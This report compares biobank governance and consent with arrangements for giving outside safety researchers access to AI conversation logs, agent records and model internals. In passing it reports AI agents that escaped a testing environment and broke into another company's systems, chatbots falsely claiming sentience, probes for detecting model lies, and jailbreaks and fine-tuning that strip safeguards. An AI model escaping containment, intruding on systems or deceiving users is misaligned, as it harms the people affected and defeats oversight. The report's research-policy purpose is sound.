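# Biobank-style governance for giving safety researchers access to AI models and user data

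## What outside researchers need and why biobanks are the comparison

A biobank is a store of biological samples and health data, kept for many future studies by approved researchers. UK Biobank, the best-known in Britain, holds records on half a million people, and more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries use them without learning whose they are. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) want something comparable. A handful of companies hold much of the evidence on how AI systems behave in ordinary use, and it consists largely of private conversations and valuable software that could be stolen. Biobanks have spent some twenty years working out who may use sensitive records, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Their experience is more useful because some of their approaches failed publicly.

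### What AI companies hold

Conversations are the most familiar part of what researchers need. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), lists what a chatbot company stores: the user's prompts and uploaded files, the system's replies, what the user did next (rating an answer, asking for another), and metadata such as timestamps, system version, refusals and usage policy violations.

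AI agents, systems that carry out a task by running commands or operating other software, leave longer records than conversations do. Each record contains the instructions, every call to an outside tool and what the tool returned. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people for one study of its coding agent, Claude Code. Conversations and agent records make up a company's deployment logs. When something goes badly wrong, the company also assembles an incident file with the relevant logs and its own account of how it had set up the system.

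Outside researchers also need access to the model's internals. These are the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the activations (the numbers it computes while running), and the unedited reasoning it writes before answering.

### What outsiders can do without the companies

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, but Claude Opus 5.5 kept doing so through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped recommending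 help sooner.

This is good evidence about the models, and no company had to cooperate. But it cannot show how often real people in crisis get a bad reply. The simulated user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time, and the test bypassed the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

Researchers can get real chat logs from users willing to share them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. Because these users came forward after something had gone wrong, their logs can show what happens in bad cases but not how common such cases are.

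European data protection law helps researchers collect more conversations, since it entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used that right to obtain and donate 138,000 conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from volunteers whom a data provider recruited and paid. These collections are far bigger, but people still choose whether to be in them, and someone who confided a crisis to a chatbot has an obvious reason to stay out.

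### The case for access in 2024 and what has changed

Nicholas argued in August 2024 that this was not enough. Companies let outsiders attack their models in tests to find possible problems, but disclosed almost nothing about the problems that occurred in actual use. He called this the "use case information gap" and gave policymakers three reasons to close it.

One argument for giving outside researchers usage data was that nobody can rank risks without knowing how often they occur. Parents and teachers had expected ChatGPT to bring a surge of cheating, but early research found high school students cheating no more than before. Another argument was that rules involve trade-offs. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, and without usage data nobody outside the company could tell whether the misinformation this prevented outweighed the useful answers it blocked.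 The last was that nobody has thought to look for some harms. Strangers can see a dangerous craze on social media, but they can't see a chatbot giving dangerous advice in a private conversation.

Nicholas saw three routes: users could donate their logs, companies could publish statistics, or companies could give researchers direct access under technical protection. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether direct access could protect privacy well enough. At the time, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. NTIA, a US government agency, took a compatible view that spring. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) said the degree of access should depend on the research question, and warned of legal risk to researchers, security risk to companies and privacy risk to the people in the data.

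Data donation has grown since then, as the datasets above show, but direct access has expanded less. The main step is a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations through summaries, without reading the conversations themselves. Anthropic (2026) concedes much of Nicholas's argument, acknowledging that the analyses companies publish often answer the companies' own questions and that public datasets skew toward casual use.

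### Three requests

An access programme that suits one kind of research can be useless for another. Three hypothetical requests, all close to work that people are already attempting, show how researchers' needs differ.

In request A, a team wants to know how often users in crisis receive harmful replies. Scripted tests and volunteers' logs can't establish that rate because neither shows how many conversations with users in crisis there are overall. The team needs a random sample of real conversations, including those of people who would never volunteer, or at least a reliable count from such a sample. It may not need to read many of the conversations if it can check that the person or system doing the counting got it right.

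In request B, investigators want to know why a group of AI agents acted outside their instructions. They have to read the full records of particular runs, step by step, because counts can't explain the behavior and a summary may omit the line that does. This kind of investigation has a narrow precedent. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. This was the only outside investigation, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

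In request C, a researcher has built an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and flags, say, a lie or a dangerous request. The researcher wants to know whether it works on real users' prompts. Researchers can do much of this work without a company's help. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four models with public weights, and found that access to one hidden layer was crucial but access to more layers was not.

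The examples are the difficult part. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) says that developers almost always train such probes on synthetic text, and it treats a builder who knows nothing about real traffic as one of two standard cases. Probes built without that knowledge can fail in use. In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. So request C involves both private conversations and model internals.

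### How a biobank works

UK Biobank ran a pilot with 3,800 people in 2005 and 2006, then did its main recruitment from April 2007 to August 2010. It recruited 503,317 volunteers aged 40 to 69, all living near one of 22 centres in England, Scotland and Wales. *UK Biobank* (Sudlow, Gallacher and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's purpose as investigating the genetic and other causes of the diseases of middle and old age. Each participant visited a centre, answered questions about health and lifestyle, had measurements taken and gave samples. Each also agreed to let the project follow their health records and to let academic and commercial researchers anywhere use the data for health-related research in the public interest. Ethicists call this broad consent, which means agreeing to a range of future studies under stated rules rather than to a named study.

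UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. An Oversight Committee report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026) describes the process from application to paper. The institution has to show a track record of legitimate health research, and staff check each researcher's background. The team then describes its project, confirms that it is health-related and in the public interest, and states which tier of data it wants. An access committee approves or refuses applications, and can refer them to ethics advisers or a panel of participants. After approval, the institution signs a non-negotiable three-year contract.

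Researchers get access to the data only after these steps. The data are de-identified (staff have removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers) but still record-level, with a separate entry for each person. Until 2024 most teams downloaded their own copies; since then nearly all new projects have had to work on UK Biobank's cloud platform. Researchers must report every year, publish their findings, and return their results for others to use. Staff check publications against the approved project and their authors against the list of registered researchers. UK Biobank counts more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers from this process.

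At first, applicants had to specify a question and received only the data for it. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data arrived, the committee began to allow exploratory projects as well. Nicholas worries about AI harms that nobody has thought of, and looking for them would also require exploratory projects. These are harder to judge in advance because applicants cannot say what they will find.

### The Five Safes

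UK Biobank describes its controls using the Five Safes, a framework that breaks an access decision into five questions. Britain's Office for National Statistics published the original four-part version in 2003.

| Part | Question | UK Biobank's example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use lawful, ethical and sensible? | Only approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these users handle the data properly? | Staff vet all researchers |
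| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal someone? | Researchers receive de-identified data |
| Safe settings | Does the place of analysis limit misuse and mistakes? | A contract with strict security requirements |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | Staff review researchers' publications |

Despite the name, a system need not be safe on all five counts, because tight controls in some areas can make up for looser ones in others. Guidance on the Five Safes website illustrates this with two extremes. A publisher who releases a file to the world cannot control who uses it or why, so the data must be fully anonymised. In a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved researchers analyse records that they cannot take away, the records can stay very detailed because the other four controls are tight. Request B depends on this trade-off because heavy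 editing of the agents' records would destroy the evidence. The protection has to come from the choice of investigators, the place where they read the records and the checks on what they take out.

A custodian, the body that holds the data and is answerable for their use, can also interpret the five headings loosely. UK Biobank counted a contract as its safe setting and a review of publications as its safe output. The UK Data Service, which gives researchers access to confidential data, uses a secure lab for the first and screens results before release for the second. These interpretations differ greatly in practice, because a paper can disclose no confidential data while whole files of records leave separately. UK Biobank had no airlock, a checkpoint that files must pass before they leave, when sellers advertised its participants' records online in April 2026. The University of Manchester's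 *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes a staged reopening that is still under way.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Open Data Institute (ODI) points out that the Five Safes developed around data held by government agencies. Extending the framework to AI companies is a bigger change than extending it to biobanks was.

UK Biobank's participants volunteered for research, whereas people open a chatbot to draft a letter or fix a bug, and few have outside researchers in mind. Anthropic's pilot shows how far a company can reduce this difference through sampling. It excluded business customers and, for Claude Code, drew only on consumers who had opted in to having their data used for improvements. Opting in is a real choice, but a weaker one than volunteering for research. A mistake could also harm people who are not in any dataset because, as Nicholas warned, users who fear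 exposure may give up uses of AI that help them.

The custodian's interests differ as well. UK Biobank is a charity whose data is used to study disease, and a grim finding about dementia does not hurt the charity. An AI company that approves request A may be approving research that brings it bad publicity. Drug trials, which Nicholas also cites, are a closer match on this point because the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to share trial data about their own products, so the decision to share does not rest with the manufacturer alone. Biobanks offer less guidance on this conflict of interest. When UK Biobank itself was the subject of an inquiry after the 2026 breach, all five members of the inquiry came from its own committees, and an independent risk expert advised them.

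Conversation logs are harder to anonymise than most biobank data because they are free text, while biobank data are mostly measurements and codes. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that even the family doctors' records the government cleared for UK Biobank's researchers in February 2026 are coded. UK Biobank treats free text in clinical notes as indirectly identifying and withholds it. Under that rule, nearly every conversation log would be withheld. A conversation with the names removed can still include the user's town, an illness and a quarrel with a brother who never agreed to share anything. Biobanks have a milder form of this problem, since a genome carries information about relatives.

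Biobanks hold nothing comparable to model weights. Stolen health records expose people, but stolen weights are a working system that the thief can run without the company's safeguards and that nobody can recall. More limited access carries some of the same danger. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to copy models' abilities and extract their training data. Even logs can help competitors. Nicholas cites Berkeley researchers who spent about $300 training an existing model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations to turn it into a rival chatbot.

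The closest biobank precedent for Request C is UK Biobank's handling of whole genomes. UK Biobank never let anyone download its participants' full genome sequences, at first because the files were impractically large, and scientists got used to bringing their code to the data. Request C could work the same way. The researcher would send the probe to the company, which would run it on real prompts inside its own systems and return the scores without releasing the weights or the prompts.

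## Settling whether users' conversations may be used for research

UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to research before anyone had planned most of the studies that now use their data. Ethicists have long argued over whether that counts as informed consent. An AI company that wants to give researchers access to its logs faces the same problem. It can ask users about each study, ask once for consent to future research, or not ask at all.

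### Can anyone consent to a study that does not exist yet?

Medical researchers traditionally asked for consent to one study at a time, after explaining the project and its risks. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains why this suits biobanks badly. A biobank may use the same samples in hundreds of projects a year and keep them for decades, and it recruits people before anyone has thought of most of the research. Asking each time costs money, and the people who don't reply may differ from those who do, which would bias the results.

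Most biobanks therefore use broad consent. The standard objection is that consent must be informed, and people can't be informed about a study that hasn't been designed yet. Bjørn Hofmann made a version of this objection in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*. Defenders had called broad consent acceptable if the biobank handled data safely, let people withdraw and sent new research to an ethics board. Hofmann answered that such criteria either rule out all research or miss the important problems, and that broad consent could threaten trust in research.

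Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that a person who understands a biobank's rules knows most of what they need to be informed about. Once the biobank has the blood sample, the physical risk is over. The remaining risks are that someone may leak the data or that researchers may do work the participant finds objectionable. How likely these are depends mainly on the biobank's rules and competence, and much less on any one study. Mikkelsen and colleagues concede that ordinary broad consent does little to protect people's values over the long run, and they want strong ethical review and continuing communication added to it. In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) also look to governance for the solution.

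This is a good reply, but it makes the consent only as good as the governance. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) explains that a research ethics committee approved UK Biobank as a whole in April 2021, and that UK Biobank itself grants access to individual researchers. When sellers advertised its records online, the governance that participants had agreed to rely on had failed.

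Broad consent also needs limits. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* distinguishes it from blanket consent, which permits any future use. Regulators have enforced this distinction. *Dynamic Consent: a potential solution to some of the challenges* recounts how Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended LifeGene, a national biobank that had already recruited many people, because the biobank described its research too vaguely when asking for consent.

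### Asking more often, or in more detail

| Model | What the person agrees to | What happens when someone proposes a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific consent | One described study | Researchers ask again |
| Broad consent | Kinds of research under stated rules | The custodian or a committee checks that the study fits |
| Tiered consent | Categories the person picks, such as cancer research | The custodian checks the study against those choices |
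| Dynamic consent | Settings the person can change online | The person gets a notice or a request, as they prefer |
| Opt-out | Nothing | The custodian includes the data unless the person has objected |

Dynamic consent has attracted the most debate. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) proposes an online account where participants can see how researchers have used their samples, and give or revoke permission as their circumstances change. Machine-readable preferences would accompany the data, so later recipients would know what each participant had allowed.

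Critics think this burdens participants too much. The Ethics Blog (2013) pictures hundreds of thousands of people spending the rest of their lives as ethical gatekeepers, while researchers come and go as they please. Kaye and colleagues answer that nobody has to take part that actively, since a participant can give broad consent through the same account and ask for no updates.

Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, raise a more basic objection. If broad consent can never be informed, researchers must refuse it even from people who want to give it, and most German cancer patients in one study preferred it. Bruns and Winkler also distinguish telling people about each study from asking their permission for each study. A biobank could announce every new project and let anyone who dislikes one withdraw, which they call dynamically informed broad consent. But they define dynamic consent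 as asking permission study by study, which Kaye and colleagues never insisted on. The two sides could probably agree on broad consent with notices as a starting point.

That arrangement would be cheaper for a chatbot company than for a biobank. Kaye and colleagues count building the interface and teaching people to use it among the costs, but chatbot users already log in to an account with a settings page.

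Tiered consent transfers less well. Mikkelsen and colleagues object that research rarely falls into neat categories, such as public or private, and that participants have to work out a sensible set of choices themselves. For chat logs, the obvious tiers would be topics, so a user could offer coding sessions and withhold anything about health. A person or a model would then have to read every conversation to assign it to a tier.

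### What happened when use outran expectations

In 1990, researchers at Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. According to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, tribe members had asked an anthropologist at the university for help with the disease. About 400 people signed a form that let the team "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", believing the research was about diabetes. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* gives lower numbers but also says the researchers had mentioned only diabetes.

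The team did not find the genetic link it was looking for. Researchers then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of these studies at a dissertation presentation in 2003, and the tribe sued the following year. Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the university settled in April 2010 for $700,000, paid to 41 tribe members. The university also returned the samples.

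*Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* says the university's ethics board had approved studies of schizophrenia as well as diabetes, and the words "behavioral/medical disorders" arguably cover both. This didn't help the researchers, because the people who gave blood had understood that they were agreeing to something narrower. Nanibaa' Garrison later interviewed researchers about the case. Those who saw any effect on their own work described a need to protect themselves by getting broad consent or avoiding indigenous communities. Broader wording might have protected the university in court, but it would not have told the Havasupai what the researchers were doing.

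The government closed England's care.data programme in 2016, before it had misused any data. A 2012 law let a national body collect patients' records from family doctors every month, for planning and research, unless a patient objected. The National Health Service (NHS) announced this in January 2014 with a leaflet addressed to households. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) lists the leaflet's faults. It looked like junk mail, did not explain the name care.data, and had no opt-out form. It described the benefits but left out the risks, including a small risk of re-identification that the national body acknowledged. *Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data* cites a survey of 1,400 people in which 23% remembered receiving the leaflet and 45% did not understand the scheme. Within weeks, the protests were so strong that the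 NHS suspended the programme.

Carter and colleagues conclude that care.data had legal authority but lacked a social licence, meaning the public's acceptance that an activity is legitimate. Most people don't read consent forms closely and instead go by whether they trust the institution, whether taking part is voluntary and whether the work serves the public. All three were in doubt for care.data, since one of its stated aims was economic growth and its records included what patients had told their doctors in confidence.

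An AI company starts with less public trust than the NHS had, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. If users first learn from the news that outsiders have been studying their conversations, a clause in the terms of service will not be enough to keep the programme running.

### What chatbot users have agreed to

Terms of service are a contract that typically lets the company use conversations to run, secure and improve the product, and anyone who refuses them cannot use the product. As a basis for outside research, accepting them is closer to receiving the care.data leaflet than to signing UK Biobank's consent form.

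A setting that permits model training can reflect a more deliberate choice, depending on how the company presents it. In August 2025 Anthropic asked consumer users to decide whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". EU law does not accept a pre-ticked box as consent. Even a real choice about training does not show whether a user would agree to research. Someone might gladly help a university study suicide prevention but not want to improve a commercial product, and another person might accept training but hate the thought of a stranger reading about their divorce.

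Asking users to opt in to outside research would most closely match the biobank model. The request would have to specify what kinds of research it covers, who approves the studies, whether people or only software will read their conversations, and how to withdraw. A separate setting for human reading seems worth adding, because users probably care most about that.

*Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) points out that a right to withdraw does little for people who have forgotten that they agreed. It describes a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank access to all future medical records, which years later include mental illness or domestic violence. It proposes limiting access to future identifiable records to a fixed period, such as five years. Chatbot users face the same problem, since someone who agrees to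 research use while debugging a spreadsheet may be writing about a miscarriage a year later. An annual reminder that they have agreed would cost the company little. After a user withdraws, the company can keep their conversations out of new samples, but it can't remove them from published totals or from a model it has already trained.

Children are a separate difficulty, which UK Biobank avoided by recruiting only people over 40. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a child can consent to an online service's use of their data at 16, though countries may lower that age to as little as 13. Companies often do not know a user's age. Leaving out every suspected minor would be cautious, but it would omit some of the people most at risk from request A. Software could count those users' conversations without any outsider reading them.

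Business customers usually have contracts under which the AI company handles data on their instructions. An employee typing into a work account cannot give the employer's data to a university, and the employer cannot simply waive the employee's privacy. Anthropic left business customers out of its pilot, which is sensible for a study of personal conversations. Excluding them from a study of agents would leave a serious gap, since businesses run so many agents.

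Users also cannot consent on behalf of the people they write about, and a programme cannot ask those people through a settings page. Consent therefore cannot cover everything in a conversation log, and any programme needs a further justification for using third parties' information. GDPR does not require researchers to notify each of these people where doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

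### What European and British law allow

Article 6 of GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 adds a condition for sensitive categories such as health, religion, sex life and political opinions. A random sample of conversations will contain all of these. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

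To satisfy Article 6, a company that does not ask for consent would most likely rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final guidance on this basis in November 2026. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the company must need the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Their reasonable expectations count in that balance. The need condition matters most for access programmes. If a less intrusive method would work just as well, the company may not use this basis, so it could not rely on it to share the text of conversations with researchers who could answer their question from totals.

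The research route under Article 9 requires an EU or national law that permits the research and provides safeguards. Where no such law exists, the company can ask for explicit consent, which may be broad or dynamic according to the EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research (2026). Recital 33, in GDPR's preamble, supports consent to "certain areas" of research when its full purpose is not yet known. The EDPB has read this narrowly. Rothstein and colleagues quote its view that no one can rely on broad consent to use health data for any kind of unspecified research. A request for consent to "AI safety research" might therefore be too vague, but a narrower area such as "how chatbots respond to users in crisis" is probably specific enough.

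Article 89 of GDPR requires safeguards whichever basis applies. Researchers must use as little personal data as the purpose allows and avoid identifying people where they can. GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) reports that, under another EDPB draft, the same file can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

Who counts as a scientific researcher is still unsettled. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research cover commercial bodies and set six indicative factors for genuine research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). The European Commission has proposed adding a definition to GDPR itself. Wyber (2026) says in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that this would be the first such definition in the operative text of any EU law. In late November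 2026 negotiations had not begun, and Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* asked lawmakers to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation. A narrow definition could deny safety evaluators outside universities the use of the research provisions.

The ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains that a 2025 UK Act covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial. The Act also sets out when consent can extend to broader areas of related research.

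### What American law allows

The main US research rule, the Common Rule, governs federally funded studies of people. Since January 2019 it has included broad consent as an option, which Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, describe as limited to storing and reusing identifiable information and samples. Researchers can more easily de-identify health records and use them without notice, consent or outside oversight, and Rothstein and colleagues think this may lead them to skip broad consent altogether. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that de-identification does not prevent harms to groups, such as stigma, or the breach of trust when a study departs from what people expected, both of which the Havasupai complained about.

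The Common Rule would largely not apply to de-identified chat logs, and it doesn't cover research that an AI company funds itself in any case. The company is constrained mainly by its own privacy policy, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that break their promises to consumers. De-identification is the weak point, because it works poorly on free text.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a less obvious obstacle. It forbids some companies from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, with no exception for research. It applies to services that carry messages for the public or that store or process data on customers' behalf. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Users write to a chatbot rather than through it to another person, so the company looks more like a recipient than a carrier, and the Act lets recipients consent to disclosure.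 The storage rule protects data only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes other than storing or processing them. A company that trains on conversations has that authority. Business customers who have kept their data out of training have a better claim to protection.

A cautious company would therefore get users' consent before letting outsiders read their conversations, or would release results without the conversations' contents. The Act is looser about metadata, except when the recipient is a government body. A company that could give timestamps to a university might therefore have to withhold them from a state AI institute.

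### A court order needs nobody's consent

The largest known disclosure of chatbot conversations to outsiders came through a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted, a duty that lasted until September. In November Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

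OpenAI did not ask users for permission or let them opt out. The judges relied on the size of the sample, the de-identification and a protective order restricting who could see the logs. Stein also noted that users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

The order should not be treated as a precedent for research access, because a court can compel a company to share what it may not share voluntarily. But a company can keep a promise to delete chats within 30 days only if no judge orders otherwise, and to be honest with users, any consent form should say so. The order also shows that a company can draw and de-identify a random sample of millions of conversations when required to, which is the kind of sample Request A needs.

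### Donated conversations

Data donation avoids most of these legal problems because users themselves hand over their conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known collection, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT through a public website to anyone who agreed to let them record and publish the chats. They gathered a million conversations, but warned that the site was popular with people in computing and that its anonymity may have attracted users who wanted to write things they would avoid under their own names.

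Other researchers ask users for their existing chat histories. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) put up flyers at a US university and paid students up to $20 for their complete ChatGPT exports. They received 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and anonymised the messages before any researcher read them. An ethics board approved the study. To protect privacy, the team collected no demographic details, so it could not say which subjects the students were taking. A larger study, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, had 2,626 paid donors and more than 1.1 million prompts.

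More donors make the estimates more precise but not less biased. If people who have discussed suicide with a chatbot are half as likely to donate as everyone else, a sample will understate their share by roughly half, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Researchers can correct for age or country if they know them, but not for a user's wish to keep certain conversations private, because the only evidence of that wish is in the missing conversations.

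Opting out creates the same bias on a much smaller scale. *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms* reports that just over 5% of NHS patients have opted out of research use of their data, at rates that vary by age, sex and region. This is a minor problem for researchers because nearly 95% of patients remain in the data.

### What each request would need

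Request A, to measure the rate of harmful replies to users in crisis, can't rely on opt-in consent because it also has to count replies to people who would decline. It needs a random sample under an opt-out that users have heard of. Software would do the counting inside the company, and only totals would leave. In the EU, the company could argue legitimate interests under Article 6, but it would still need a research law that satisfies Article 9, so it may have to start with the countries that have one. Someone also has to check that the software counts correctly. Outside researchers could read conversations from users who had explicitly agreed to that, and company staff could repeat the check on a random sample to find out whether the volunteers' conversations were unusual.

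For request B, the basis depends on who was running the agents that misbehaved. If the company was running them in its own tests, as in the Hugging Face incident, the records may contain no users' conversations, and the investigators need permission from the company and any firm whose systems the agents entered. If a customer was running them, the investigators need the customer's authorisation. The best way to get it is through a clause in the original contract that lets outside investigators read the records after a serious incident. People whose emails or files the agents opened will not have agreed to anything. Legitimate interests is a plausible basis for using their ordinary data, since the investigators need the full records, but sensitive details must either meet an Article 9 condition or be removed before the investigators start.

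Request C involves running a researcher's probe over real prompts. Users who have knowingly agreed to let their chats improve the company's models have agreed to something close to this, as long as the company runs the probe and releases only scores. They haven't agreed to let the researcher read the prompts, but the researcher can't tell from scores alone whether the probe was right. To check the probe, company staff could label a sample of prompts following the researcher's instructions, or the researcher could label prompts from users who had opted in to outside research. Access to the model's activations doesn't in itself require users' permission, but activations computed from someone's private message may count as personal data, so they should stay inside the company with the prompts.

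## Choosing how much access a research question needs

Once a company has a legal basis for using its logs, it still has to decide how much access to the logs and the model each researcher should get. The usual answer is the least access that the research question requires. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call this "minimally sufficient access". UK Biobank's early applicants worked under a similar rule.

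The rule is easy to misapply, because a leak is much easier to notice than a study that missed something for lack of access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that too much access can let a dangerous model spread irreversibly, while too little can leave safety research unprepared for later models. There is also little evidence about what each kind of access lets researchers do, so a company setting the level is partly guessing.

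How much access researchers need depends on the claim they want to make. Suppose a team wants to show that a model can't help anyone build a weapon. The team asks the model for help a thousand times through the ordinary chat interface, and it refuses every time. The safeguards worked on those prompts, but the model may still have the knowledge, and more refusals would not rule that out. In a good application, researchers would state the claim, describe the evidence that would prove it wrong, and request the lowest level of access at which they could find that evidence.

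Exploratory projects can't be so specific, but they can start with little access and agree in advance which findings would justify more. Researchers can also develop their methods on a substitute. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and send them to the company to run on the real ones. The paper also argues that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had, so researchers should publish that with their results.

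### Four levels of access to user data

Published totals, such as the share of conversations about health, carry the least risk because little can leak, apart from very small counts that might point to a person. The totals can show scale and trends, but they can't answer a question the company didn't ask, and outsiders can't check how the company sorted the conversations.

A company can also take a question or program from a researcher, run it over the logs, and send back only the result. This can cover a random sample, but counting errors are hard to see. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, and the software that looks for these conversations catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. A researcher who sees only the total will think the problem is almost eleven times as common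 as it is. This method also carries some privacy risk, because someone who asks two overlapping questions can subtract one answer from the other and isolate a single user.

Record-level data in a secure environment solves the counting problem, because researchers can read a sample and see what the software got wrong. They can also follow an agent's run step by step and notice things they weren't looking for. They still depend on the company to extract the right records. The main danger is that a researcher recognises someone or takes out data that the checks miss.

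Full internal access lets an outside investigator search all the logs, read incident files and question staff. No other level lets an investigator look for records that the company left out. It still can't show what happened to a user after the conversation ended. Private conversations and trade secrets could leak, and preventing this depends heavily on the character of the people given access.

### Six levels of access to a model

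| Access | What it can show | What it can't show | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the released system responds to particular prompts | That a failure never happens | Working jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards); enough output to train an imitation |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How well those safeguards work in the product | Dangerous instructions |
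| Unedited reasoning | Whether the model refused, held back or failed | The model's real reasons, if its written reasoning is unfaithful | Clues for designing jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove | Whether the unmodified model would use them | Recipes for stripping out safeguards |
| Activations | What information the model represents internally | A certain interpretation, since the methods are imperfect | Design details, sometimes parameters, and the content of prompts |
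| Weights | Anything that researchers can compute from the model itself | How the company trained and deployed it | The whole model, permanently |

Small additions to an access level can make a large difference. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, the researcher could get the answer's probability from one query. But attackers have also used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture.

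Researchers rarely need their own copy of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers use an interface that lets them run any analysis they could run with full access but doesn't let them copy the parameters. Such an interface is difficult to build because, although a small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, some combinations of weights and activations would let a researcher reconstruct parameters the company meant to withhold.

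The order of the table reflects risk more than usefulness. Kembery and colleagues warn that describing access as a "spectrum" can wrongly suggest that benefits rise steadily along it. A researcher who wants to know whether a company tested its model honestly would learn more from the test records than from the weights.

### How researchers came to ask for more

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from company laboratories, 26 studied only models the laboratory had built. Of the 18 from academia, 10 used only open models and five worked only through a company's programming interface. Seven interviewees said access largely determined which projects went ahead. One recalled that their academic laboratory had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

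Missing information also caused problems. One researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed a particular training method, then learned that the company hadn't used it. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" offering log-probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions and better documentation. They also found that ordinary queries were enough for much of the evaluation work at the time, but not for research into how models work internally.

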